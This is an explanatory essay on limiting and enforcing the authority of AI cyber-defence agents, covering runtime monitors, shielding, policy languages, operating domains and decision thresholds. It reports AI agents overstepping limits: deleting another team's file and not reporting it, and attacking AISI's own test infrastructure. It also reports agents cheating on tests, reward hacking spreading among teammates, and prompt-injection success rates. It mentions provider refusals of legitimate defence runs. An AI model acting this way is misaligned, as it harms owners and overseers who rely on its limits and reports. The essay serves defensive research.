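| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. Tampering matters less on a live network, where there may be no score, but the other two matter a great deal. In one scenario Faisal describes, someone asked an agent to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent freed the space by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without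 reporting it. An agent that isolates a server in the middle of an approved migration makes much the same mistake and may do more damage.

The ranking is more reliable than the individual numbers. The usual 95 percent interval would be of little help with so few scenarios, and the published interval for Claude Opus 5.5 already runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Nobody has shown that the rates carry over to defence. If they did, an agent that handled 200 incidents a day would take an unwanted shortcut in one or two of them at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, and in about eight at Claude Fable 5.2's. With a fixed catalogue, the rate of unlisted operations is zero whichever model the owner installs, as long as the agent has no other route to the system.

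Tests on security tasks point the same way, although the tasks were offensive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had models break into simulated systems to find a hidden string of characters, under rules about which systems they could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat, for example by attacking a system that was not the target. A Chinese news report on the results, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates of attempted cheating from 7.8 percent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. All five models are older than the leaders in Gray Swan's table. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate, and suggests that the details of training matter more.

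In one of AISI's cases, staff had accidentally misconfigured a task so that no permitted action could solve it. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. A goal policy gives no guidance when no permitted action can achieve the goal, but an autonomic manager would at least have stayed within its listed operations. A defence agent could face the same situation if its owner told it to remove an intruder from a machine the agent had no permission to change.

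How often agents cheat also depends heavily on their surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. Teams of defence agents that share a log of closed incidents might spread shortcuts in the same way, so an owner cannot apply a rate measured on one agent working alone to a team.

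If an owner tries to fix this by listing forbidden shortcuts in the agent's instructions, the list will cover only the shortcuts that somebody thought of. Efroni built a test of whether a warning also prevents exploits that it does not cover. The test plants detectable shortcuts in command-line tasks and varies how much the instructions reveal about them.

Cheating is also only part of what users complain about. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories, and only 6.0 percent fell under reward hacking, compared with 17.2 percent under destructive actions and 43.4 percent under overeagerness. Nobody verified the reports, and people seldom post about an agent that behaved well, so the figures don't show how common these behaviours are.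 Still, they suggest that an owner who chooses a model by its cheating rate alone will miss many of the ways an agent can exceed what its owner wanted.

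## Can limits be enforced on actions nobody listed?

Engineers of autonomic systems could rely on a rule engine to apply each policy exactly as written. They can't rely on a language model to do the same. If its owner writes the policy into its instructions, everything else the model has read also affects what it does, and it sometimes acts against the policy. A component outside the model can still enforce the policy. The owner of a defence agent therefore has to decide, for each limit, whether to state it to the agent or enforce it from outside.

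### Stated limits and enforced limits

A stated limit works only through the agent's own choices. For example, the owner might write "never isolate the login server" in the instructions, or the developer might train the model to avoid destructive commands. Ponder's refrain policies were also part of the manager they restrained, but ordinary code applied them.

An enforced limit holds no matter what the agent chooses to do. Credentials can enforce one. For example, a database rejects any command from a login without the necessary rights. An enforcement point, which is a component between the agent and the effector, can also enforce a limit by inspecting each proposed action and permitting, changing or blocking it.

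Testers can measure how often an agent respects a stated limit, but the result is a rate that applies to the conditions of the test. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) used the AgentDojo benchmark, in which office assistants come across instructions that an attacker has hidden in emails and files. With no defence, the attack succeeded 39.9 percent of the time against an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rate was 6.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.8 percent for Meta-SecAlign-70B, two models with stronger built-in resistance. With an enforcement point in front of the tools, the rates for these two fell to 0.5 and 0.3 percent. On another benchmark, reminders to follow only the user's task did little. These models are old now, and newer ones may resist better, but better training still only lowers the rate.

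Enforcement can guarantee that a limit holds on every run if every route from the agent to the system passes through the check, the rule forbids what the owner meant it to forbid, and the agent cannot change the check or its own permissions. The first condition is easy to break by accident. For example, Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its external tools, so the owner does not have to alter the agent's code, but Shi and colleagues warn that the proxy does not cover tools built into the agent.

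Some enforcement points use a language model as the judge. This puts the check outside the agent, but some of the model's verdicts will still be wrong.

### What a monitor can guarantee

The theory of enforcement is older than language models and does not depend on how the monitored program works. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and operating-system access controls are monitors of this kind. The monitor only has to recognise a forbidden step when one comes up, so it does not need to predict the program or hold a list of everything it might do.

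Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

1. Each run can be judged by itself. A ban on leaking secrets through a program's behaviour fails this condition, because the leak depends on how the program would have behaved if the secret had been different.
2. Once a partial run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
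3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it halts the program if it tries to send a message in the second state. An owner could use the same monitor to stop a defence agent from uploading anything after it has opened customer records.

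Basin et al. (2012) restate the requirement that the sequence of actions be enough to determine whether the system complies. On a live network, if an agent can also isolate machines through a switch that the monitor does not watch, the monitor's record is incomplete and it can no longer guarantee compliance.

Schneider also concluded that monitors placed one after another enforce all their policies together, so an owner can add limits one at a time. His second conclusion was that a stricter policy also enforces any weaker one it implies. The strictest possible policy forbids everything, so a defence agent under it could not act against an intruder.

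Ligatti, Bauer and Walker ruled out this kind of overblocking by definition in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). They counted a monitor as enforcing a policy only if its output always complies and it preserves the meaning of runs that already comply. Besides halting the program, their monitors could suppress single actions and insert new ones, an idea that *More Enforceable Security Policies* had introduced in 2002. They proved that these editing monitors can enforce more than safety properties, including some liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens.

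### Two rules worked through

On a network of 2,000 hosts, the rule "never isolate more than 5 percent of hosts in an hour" sets a limit of 100. The monitor records the time each time the agent isolates a host. When the agent asks to isolate another, the monitor deletes every entry more than 60 minutes old and counts the rest. If there are already 100, it refuses. Otherwise it adds the new time and lets the command through. This works for any agent, trained or scripted, because the check doesn't depend on why the agent wants to isolate the host.

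The limit's effect also depends on how the monitor counts. A counter that reset on the hour would let the agent isolate 100 hosts at 10:59 and another 100 at 11:00. Five agents with separate counters could together isolate a quarter of the network. And if a single firewall command cuts off an office with 250 machines, the monitor has to count all 250. Counting them is easy with a typed "isolate host" tool, but with a command line the monitor must first work out what the command will do. All rules based on an action's consequences share this difficulty.

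The rule "service is eventually restored" is different because a monitor can never detect a violation of it. Suppose the agent isolates a file server, and three hours later the server is still offline. The agent has not broken the rule, because it may reconnect the server in the fourth hour, and the same is true after three days. Even if the monitor could detect a violation, blocking the agent's next action would not reconnect the server.

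A deadline helps with part of this. Schneider points out that a ban on denying someone a resource forever is not a safety property, but a ban on denying it for longer than a set maximum is. A requirement such as "restored within 30 minutes" can therefore fail at a definite moment. But a monitor that can only block actions cannot stop time from passing, so it could prevent a missed deadline only by refusing to let the agent isolate the server in the first place.

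An editing monitor can do better by sending the reconnect command itself after, say, 25 minutes. But this guarantees only that the command is sent. The server may fail to start, or it may come back still carrying the ransomware and infect its neighbours. Because a timer cannot judge each case, the owner has to decide in advance whether restoring the server too late is worse than restoring it too early.

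The two rules correspond to Lupu and Sloman's distinction between authorisations and obligations. An owner can enforce a prohibition on a learned agent almost as exactly as on an autonomic manager, because the enforcement point applies the policy as written even if the agent doesn't. A duty is harder to enforce, because an outside component can't make the agent carry it out and has to do so itself.

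### Shielding

A monitor that refuses only the final, forbidden step may act too late, since earlier permitted steps can lead to a situation with no safe way out. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues addressed this for reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). Their shield is built as follows:

1. An engineer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time.
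2. The engineer supplies a simplified model of the environment, which specifies the states that may follow each action in each state.
3. An algorithm treats the situation as a game between the agent and the environment. It finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does.
4. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to keep the system among those states. It can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

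The shield works during training as well as in use, so the agent can explore without breaking the rule.

In this invented example, a company keeps three copies of a database on three servers, and at least one server must always be connected. In each round, the agent isolates one server, reconnects one or waits. Some connected servers may then fail, and the agent can restore a failed server by reconnecting it. The table lists the actions a shield would permit under three models of how many servers can fail per round.

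| Servers connected | No failures | At most one failure | Up to two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Isolate, wait | Isolate, wait | No safe action |
| 2 | Isolate, reconnect, wait | Reconnect, wait | No safe action |
| 1 | Reconnect, wait | Reconnect | No safe action |

When two servers are connected, isolating one does not itself break the rule, but the shield in the middle column blocks it because the remaining server could fail before the agent's next move. In the last column, the agent cannot guarantee keeping the rule from any state. Even if it starts with three servers connected and waits, two may fail. After it reconnects one, both connected servers may fail together.

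The shield's guarantee therefore depends on the model. On a live network, the owner seldom has a model that is both accurate and small enough to analyse, because machines and their dependencies change from week to week and an intruder is not restricted to one server per round. The shield may block every action if the owner assumes the worst, or allow a disastrous one if the owner underestimates what could go wrong. The algorithm also needs a list of the agent's possible actions in advance. Shielding can make a learned agent obey a rule exactly, but only where two of the older assumptions already hold, namely that the actions are listed and that their effects are predictable.

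In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tried to learn part of the missing model from a network's past records. Their system, C-MADF, has 18 possible actions and a graph of the stages of an investigation. It estimates cause and effect from the records and uses the result to determine which stages may follow which. At each stage, the agent can choose only actions that follow a link in the graph, and every other action has a probability of zero. For example, it cannot go from an initial alert to a completed containment without first collecting evidence.

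C-MADF also trains two learners, rewarding one most for stopping threats and the other most for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. If they disagree strongly, the system passes the decision to a person.

Like a shield, the graph removes actions before the agent chooses. But a graph learned from records can contain wrong links, and when the system has low confidence in a link, it responds with closer monitoring or escalation rather than forbidding the link. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each step has a probability of at most ρ of following a wrong link, the expected number of wrong steps in *T* steps is at most ρ*T*. With ρ at 2 percent, an investigation of 50 steps would contain at most one wrong step on average. To calculate ρ, an owner would need to know the true causes, which the software is meant to estimate.

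The evaluation used CICIoT2023, a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices in a laboratory. C-MADF wrongly labelled 1.8 percent of benign cases as attacks, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 percent for three other detectors. Without its causal model, C-MADF mislabelled 59.4 percent of benign cases. This is good evidence that the model helps to tell attacks from ordinary traffic. But C-MADF did not isolate anything on a working network, so the results do not show whether the restricted transitions prevent harmful containment.

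### Policy languages for language-model agents

Other researchers have built general languages in which an owner can write enforceable rules for an agent. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents one such language, in which a rule has three parts. The trigger is an event, such as the agent preparing to run Python code. The check is a condition, for example that the code fetches an untrusted web page and prints the contents. The enforcement is the response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action, or have the model re-examine its own plan. The last option leaves the owner relying on the model again.

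Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions and wrote 25 rules to catch risky programs it produced. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. The rules caught 91 percent if we exclude two categories in which the code turned out not to contain the intended flaw. They flagged only 3 of the 25 programs with side-channel weaknesses, which leak information indirectly, for instance through timing. The researchers, acting as the user, also let 58 flagged programs run because they judged them harmless.

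In a simulated household, Wang and colleagues' rules stopped a robot from completing any of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.62 to 54.26 percent. The checks took a few milliseconds, so speed is no objection to using them in network defence, although the researchers did not test that.

More importantly, the researchers wrote the coding rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested. To test rules on new cases, they had OpenAI's o1 model write some from a tenth of the examples. These caught 87.26 percent of the remaining risky code. Some rules failed because they protected only the system files named in the examples, not similar ones. Another rule, meant to prevent accidents with liquids, banned the robot from pouring anything, even water onto a houseplant. A rule that names bad actions can still miss those nobody listed, even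 when a reliable component enforces it.

Progent, by contrast, blocks every tool call that no rule permits. Suppose a user asks an assistant to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. A language model writes an initial policy that permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding tools to read emails and post to Slack. Once the assistant has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. If a hostile email then tells the assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger, Progent blocks the call because no rule permits it.

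Since a model writes these policies, an attacker might trick it into loosening them. Progent therefore compares each new policy *P*′ with the old policy *P*. Writing *A*(*P*) for the set of calls that *P* permits, the new policy takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An update passes if the old policy already permitted every call that the new one permits. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true together, checks this for all possible calls, so nobody has to list them. Updates that fail the check need approval. In the tests, 6 percent of updates did.

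Progent cut the attack's success rate against the GPT-4o agent from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on the other benchmark. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. The results therefore show that a model can write good policies, but they do not test the solver's protection, which works only if somebody can refuse an expansion. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, the rate on AgentDojo fell to zero.

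*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on the quality of its policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's results may lead to looser limits. Progent's solver can detect the loosening but cannot determine whether the task requires it.

Blocking by default is the safest way to treat an action nobody listed. But in network defence, an agent that needs a new kind of action then has to wait for approval while the intruder carries on.

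### Enforcement points built for cyber-defence

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) accept this trade-off in *PocketAgents* and give each defence agent a short catalogue of actions. Each agent consists of three files. The manifest specifies the event that starts the agent, the actions it may request, the fields its report must contain and the number of queries it may make. The prompt explains how to investigate, and the context file describes the local network, including trusted parts and expected services.

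The agent can read monitoring data only through a capped number of read-only queries, and it has no command line. At the end it submits a structured report with a target, supporting evidence and a yes-or-no confirmation of the attack. Ordinary code then checks that the report has the required form and that the manifest lists the requested action. A separate component changes the network only if both checks pass. Barbieri and colleagues also want the code to check that the target appears in the data the agent has seen, which would stop an agent from blocking a machine it had invented. So far they have made this check only after each run, too late to prevent any action.

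Two agents were tested in an emulated company network against an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. Of 36 attempted runs, 18 ended before any investigation because the model providers rejected the requests. In 13 of the other 18, the agent blocked the attacker's connection 26 to 76 seconds after receiving its first prompt, which limited the intrusion to one machine and prevented any theft. Four runs produced no valid report, and in one the agent concluded there was no confirmed attack. In all five, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

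In one of the invalid runs, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight reports during the investigation but left the report out of its final answer. The code rejected the answer, as designed, because an earlier report might reflect evidence that the agent had since reconsidered. The attack then ran to completion. Strict enforcement protects the network from the agent's mistakes, but the network has no protection from the intruder while the agent's output is being rejected. Better models should reduce this risk. GPT-5.2 blocked the attack in all six of its runs, while GPT-4o mini blocked it in two of six.

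The agents could also make distinctions that a crude rule would miss. In one run, harmless monitoring traffic and the attacker's signals went to the same outside address on different ports, and the agent blocked only the port the attacker was using.

The 18 runs provide little evidence of how well the enforcement point does its main job. No agent requested an action outside its catalogue, so the check for such requests never had to refuse anything. The only available action was a network block. Every run included an attack, so the runs did not measure how often the agents would cut off legitimate traffic. A block on the wrong shared server would pass both checks if the report had the right form.

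*CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for defending the software in cars that is meant to check whether an action is appropriate as well as listed. Before any step runs, a guard checks that the objective is on an approved list, that this kind of action suits the objective, that every input came from an authenticated source, and that the action writes only to trusted destinations. A separate language model also judges whether the action serves the objective. The action goes ahead only if the fixed rules and the model both approve it. This is a sensible way to use a fallible model in enforcement, because its mistakes can block a useful action but cannot permit one that the rules forbid.

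The way CyberLLM handles refusals is more questionable. Its responses can be soft, moderate or hard, and if the guard refuses a step, the agent plans again at a higher level. The guard checks the new plan too, but it may have refused the original action because the evidence was too weak, which is a poor reason to propose a more drastic one.

Petrovic and colleagues tested how well the system finds vulnerabilities. In nine code modules with 47 planted flaws, fixed rules found 16, and adding GPT-4o raised the total to about 33, with no false alarms in two clean files. They also conclude that the system never carries out an unsafe action without approval, but none of these tests measured the guard, so that conclusion is based only on the design.

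An action approved in advance can also become unsafe while it is under way. For example, an agent might have permission to isolate a group of servers one by one, but staff might switch a critical service over to that group just as it starts. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a MAPE-K loop that supervises an agent both before and during execution. The loop monitors each action, compares it with written policies, and can pause it, roll it back or hand control to a person. In simulated trials with robots, it intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, agents continued unsafely in every case without the loop and in 22.2 percent of cases with it. IBM's loop might therefore also be used to supervise a learned agent. However, it has had no comparable test in cyber-defence, and even in simulation it was far less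 reliable at catching problems during an action than at blocking unauthorised actions beforehand.

### Why least privilege helps less here

Least privilege is the principle that each user or program should have only the access its task requires. It works well for an office assistant. An assistant that summarises emails does not need to send any, so its owner can withhold the sending tool, and most serious attacks then fail.

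An intruder could turn up on any of a company's 2,000 machines, so a defence agent that has to isolate whichever one is infected needs authority over all of them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the privileges a task needs. Such attacks can do fairly limited harm through an email assistant, but through a defence agent with only the privileges it needs, they could shut down the whole company.

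The principle still removes some dangers. An agent that isolates and reconnects machines does not need to delete files, read passwords or create accounts. It should also have no rights over its own enforcement point, credentials or logs. These restrictions limit the kinds of harm the agent can do, though not the number of machines it can affect.

Owners can reduce that number, but each method has a drawback. If they exempt the most important servers, an intruder who reaches one is safe from the agent. If they give ten agents 200 machines each, one faulty agent can isolate at most 200, but the agents must coordinate whenever an intruder moves between their areas. Barbieri and colleagues propose a coordinator for decisions at different scales but have not yet tested it.

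Authority can also depend on the situation. Schneider notes that richer policies can take an application's current state into account when defining minimum access. For example, an owner could issue credentials for a machine only while an open alert names it. On a normal day, the agent would then have authority over a handful of machines instead of 2,000. The alerts would become the weak point, because an attacker who can trigger a false one can give the agent authority over that machine.

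The hourly limit works even when every machine is eligible, since it restricts the total. But it can also fail in an emergency. If a worm infects 300 machines within an hour, an agent limited to disconnecting 100 has to stop with 200 still connected, unless someone with the authority to raise the limit is available.

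## Can authority be defined by an action's consequences?

An owner who cannot list every command an agent might run can instead write rules about the commands' effects. For example, a ban on cutting off more than one branch office covers any firewall rule, route deletion or new script that would take a second office offline. But such a ban relies on the old assumption that somebody can model each action's effects, and that assumption is much weaker for an agent with a command line on a large company network.

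### The NCSC's five factors

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues in its *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An exploit either works or fails, which gives an attacker's tools a clear signal, but defensive work often has no clear sign of success. Defenders also act on the live systems they protect, so a bad patch can take down the connection staff use to work remotely.

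*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) lists five factors that Chismon suggests for judging the risk of automating an action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies these factors, in their ordinary meanings, to two kinds of containment.

| Factor | Question for the owner | Isolating one employee's laptop | Revoking every account |
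|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | How much does the action touch? | One machine | Every person and program that logs in |
| Impact | How badly does it disrupt what it touches? | One person cannot work online | Nobody can log in |
| Criticality | How much does the organisation rely on it? | Usually little | Completely |
| Predictability | How well can anyone foresee the result? | Well | Poorly, since old programs may use forgotten accounts |
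| Reversibility | How fast and how fully can someone undo it? | In minutes | Over days, as everyone gets new credentials |

These two actions are easy to rank because all five factors give the same order, but many others are harder. A new firewall rule may reach 2,000 machines and barely affect them, while isolating the login server touches one machine and stops everyone's work. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents handle risk, therefore separates what an action touches directly from what depends on the thing it touches. A load balancer, which spreads requests over several servers, scores high on dependency even if an agent only restarts it briefly.

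*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) combines similar factors in a formula adapted from banking. Expected harm is roughly the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", meaning how many systems, accounts or dollars it can reach. With invented numbers, a 2 percent chance of wrongly isolating 40 machines, at €5,000 each, gives an expected harm of €4,000. The formula is convenient, but it treats a login server the same as a laptop if its user only counts machines.

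Chismon does not present the factors as grounds for letting agents act. According to Martin, Chismon wrote that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, and that the problem of making autonomous actions safe enough to deploy is still unsolved. He advises organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts.

### The autonomic threshold

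Esposito, Bakhtin and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomic Microservice Management via Agentic AI and MAPE-K Integration*, build a judgement of risk into the MAPE-K loop itself. Their proposed agent looks after microservices, the small separate programs that make up many modern applications. In the planning step, a language model can help to rate the risk of each action:

- Low-risk actions, such as tuning a parameter or clearing out logs, do not make the system unstable even if they are wrong.
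- Medium-risk actions, such as increasing virtual memory, may cause minor instability from which the system can recover.
- High-risk actions, such as distributing keys or upgrading a system, may cause significant instability.

The agent carries out low-risk and medium-risk actions freely, but it counts the high-risk actions in each part of the plan. When the count reaches a limit α, which Esposito and colleagues call the autonomic threshold, the agent stops and alerts a person to take over. An owner can also give some high-risk actions more weight than others. For example, if replacing a certificate counts as 1, upgrading a system counts as 3, and α is 3, the agent may replace two certificates on its own but must leave the upgrade to a person.

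An owner who used this scheme for cyber-defence would need different ratings. Clearing logs may be harmless for a microservice, but during an intrusion it can destroy the only record of what the intruder did. Some actions are also dangerous because of what they make possible later. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) orders twelve classes of action by risk and places creating sub-agents, or granting credentials to another agent, at the high-risk end, although neither action has to disrupt anything when it happens.

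The threshold has another weakness if it applies to each part of a plan separately, because an agent could replace a hundred certificates one at a time without reaching it. Esposito and colleagues suggest adjusting α to the system's performance and the agent's confidence. They present the whole design as a vision and have yet to build and test it.

### SecODD's operating domain

Kang and colleagues attach authority to a combination of circumstances. SecODD, their adaptation of the rules for self-driving cars, starts with four sets: classes of assets (*A*), time windows (*T*), levels of data sensitivity (*D*) and defensive responses (*P*). The operating domain is the part of all their combinations in which the agent has authority:

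ODD<sub>sec</sub> ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

Four classes of assets, three time windows, three levels of sensitivity and seven responses would give 252 combinations, which a security team could review in a day. The list stays short because it contains responses such as "isolate" rather than individual commands, so somebody still has to work out which response a given command amounts to.

Kang and colleagues give this example of a company's domain:

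| Dimension | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production machines, sandboxed accounts | Access roles on production systems, customer-facing services |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, deployments, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal, low sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, throttle, isolate one host | Revoke every credential in the organisation, change rules across several organisations |

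Outside the domain, the agent needs more permission. For example, two people must approve an isolation that affects a customer-facing service.

A fixed table would be too rigid for emergencies, so the scheme adds a context predicate, Φ(ω, *c*). The predicate tests whether the agent may act in a situation ω given the observable context *c*, such as the severity of the incident. For example, a strong sign of ransomware, together with a recent attestation (a proof that a component is in a trusted state), may temporarily permit the agent to isolate a production machine. This example is not quite consistent with the definition, which takes ω from inside the domain, because the fixed domain forbids that action. Anyone who implements the scheme will have to choose between the definition and the example.

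The agent is also always in one of four control states:

- In *s*₀, advisory, the agent proposes an action and a person ratifies it.
- In *s*₁, reversible automated, the agent acts alone if it can undo the action within a set time, for example by quarantining a machine it can reconnect within minutes.
- In *s*₂, high-impact automated, the agent takes serious actions that someone has authorised in advance, and people must review them afterwards.
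- In *s*₃, halt, the agent is suspended and keeps only a minimal set of powers.

Events such as alarms, overrides and failed update checks move the agent between states. Kang and colleagues add due-care conditions for the organisation and an estimate of whether a qualified person can still intervene.

### How a missing migration window defeats it

The migration case is the first of two scenarios that Kang and colleagues use to evaluate SecODD. The agent is in *s*₁ when it isolates the server, and the declared domain does not include the migration window. They conclude that the action fell outside the domain.

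An auditor who knows about the migration can reach this conclusion afterwards, but the agent could not at the time. To check its authority, the agent has to supply an asset, a time window, a level of data sensitivity and a response. Nobody has told it about the migration, so it enters "normal operation" as the time window and checks the wrong combination, which may pass.

The example domain in the table would give some protection, because it requires two people to approve isolating a customer-facing service at any time. The emergency exception could remove that protection. Mass renaming looks like a strong sign of ransomware, and a healthy system should easily produce a recent attestation, so the predicate might permit the isolation even when it is a mistake.

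Kang and colleagues propose returning the agent to *s*₀ whenever information about planned changes is missing. This works if the agent can detect that the feed from the change calendar has failed, but not if the feed is running normally and staff forgot to register the migration, because the calendar then looks the same as on a day with no planned work. They also propose requiring two independent signs of ransomware, and suspending the agent's authority after repeated false alarms on the same class of critical assets.

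Kang and colleagues evaluated SecODD using scenarios rather than measurements. They describe the evaluation as analytic and its pass and fail marks as illustrative. It is reasonable evidence that an auditor could use SecODD to find out which safeguard failed, but it does not estimate how many wrongful isolations the scheme would prevent.

### How sure does the agent need to be?

An operating domain defines which responses are available, but the agent also needs a rule for how much evidence each one requires. In *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for a team of defence agents, the amount depends on the asset at risk and how reversible the action is. Decision theory offers a simple way to calculate the evidence required.

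Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way, *C* the cost of needless disruption if there is no attack, and *L* the loss that the action prevents if there is one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because the disruption is needless only when the alarm is false. Waiting has an expected cost of *pL*. Acting is therefore better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

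*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

In this invented example, 1 in every 1,000 events on a network is part of an attack. The detector raises an alert for 99 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless events. Out of 100,000 events, 100 are attacks, and 99 of them cause alerts. The other 99,900 are harmless, but 999 of them also cause alerts. Of the 1,098 alerts, 99 are correct, or about 9 percent. Most alerts are false, even though the detector is accurate, because harmless events are so much more common than attacks.

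| Action | *C* | *L* | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one host | €20,000 | €400,000 | 4.8% | €18,200 | €36,100 |
| Revoke every account | €2 million | €4 million | 33% | €1.82 million | €0.36 million |

An alert justifies isolating one host, even though the agent will be wrong roughly ten times out of eleven, but it does not justify revoking every account.

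The rule also shows how the missing migration window affects the agent's decision. During the migration, the renaming will almost certainly set off the detector whether or not there is an attack, so the alert adds almost no information and the probability of an attack stays at about 0.1 percent. An agent that knows about the migration should therefore leave the server alone, but one that doesn't will estimate the probability at 9 percent and isolate the server.

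More evidence can justify a more drastic action. Suppose a second sign appears in 90 percent of alerts caused by real attacks but in only 5 percent of false alarms. When both signs are present, the probability of an attack rises to 64 percent, well above the threshold for revoking every account. This works only if the second sign is independent of the first. Heavy disk activity would not help during the migration, because moving the data causes both the activity and the renaming.

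Gathering evidence takes time, though, and *BlueSTAR* argues that the attacker has usually moved ahead by the time a defender is most certain. Suppose a 20-minute investigation would show for certain whether each alert was real, but by then containment could prevent only a quarter of the loss. Isolating the single host immediately gains about €17,900 per alert on average, compared with about €9,000 if the agent investigates first. Revoking every account immediately loses about €1.46 million on average, while investigating first gains about €90,000. The agent should therefore isolate the host immediately but investigate before revoking the accounts.

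An agent usually has options between a drastic action and none. In the second scenario of Kang and colleagues, maintenance leaves a system's clock slightly wrong, so time-based login codes start to fail. The agent mistakes the failures for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes every credential in the organisation. Kang and colleagues would withdraw that power by default and offer milder responses, such as slowing down login attempts or asking users for more proof of identity. If asking for more proof cost €50,000 in needless disruption and prevented €1.5 million of the loss, its threshold would be 3.2 percent, and the original alert would be enough to justify it.

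This rule is a small utility policy, so it has the old problem that somebody must supply the numbers, and a modest error in one of them can change the answer. If attacks were half as common as assumed, an alert would be right 4.7 percent of the time, just below the threshold for isolating a host. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* points out that harmful events are rare and that adversaries try to make past estimates wrong. An owner should trust the rule more for the account revocation, where the probability is far below the threshold, than for a close decision about a single host.

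### Reversibility depends on the system's state

Reversibility reduces *C*. If isolating a host costs €5,000 an hour and takes four hours to undo, a false alarm costs €20,000. If someone can notice the mistake and reconnect the host within half an hour, the false alarm costs €2,500, and the threshold falls from 4.8 to 0.6 percent.

*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for agents that assist security analysts, limits an agent acting alone to reversible actions, such as isolating an email or cutting off a live session. Wiping data or destroying a credential requires human authorisation. For every action, the agent must also write a script that lets an analyst reverse it with one click.

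The difficulty is that an action's name does not determine whether it can be undone. After the agent cuts off a session, the user can log in again but may have lost unsaved work. In the migration case, a script could reconnect the server in a minute, but it would not repair a transfer that stopped halfway, with some files under their new names and others under the old ones.

The designers of these schemes also have trouble classifying actions. Esposito and colleagues list putting a service back into operation under both medium and high risk. Kang and colleagues give freezing the account of a critical program as an example of *s*₂, but in their migration scenario the agent does this in *s*₁. Either classification could be right, depending on what else is happening on the system.

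*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which is about insuring agents, scores actions from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for irreversible. Reading scores 0, adding to a database that supports rollback scores 0.20, deleting something that can be restored scores 0.70, and a permanent wipe scores 1. An organisation is supposed to override these defaults where its backups, transaction logs or approval procedures change what it can undo. It could also have the enforcement point check the latest backup before each deletion, since a deletion that could be undone one day may not be reversible the next if a backup has failed.

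Rollback can also do damage. If a shop restores last night's copy of its database, for example, it loses today's orders. The Australian government's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) counts system restoration and data rollback among the "destructive or irreversible changes" that need human approval. So if an owner permits an action because it can be rolled back, the rollback may need more authority than the action did.

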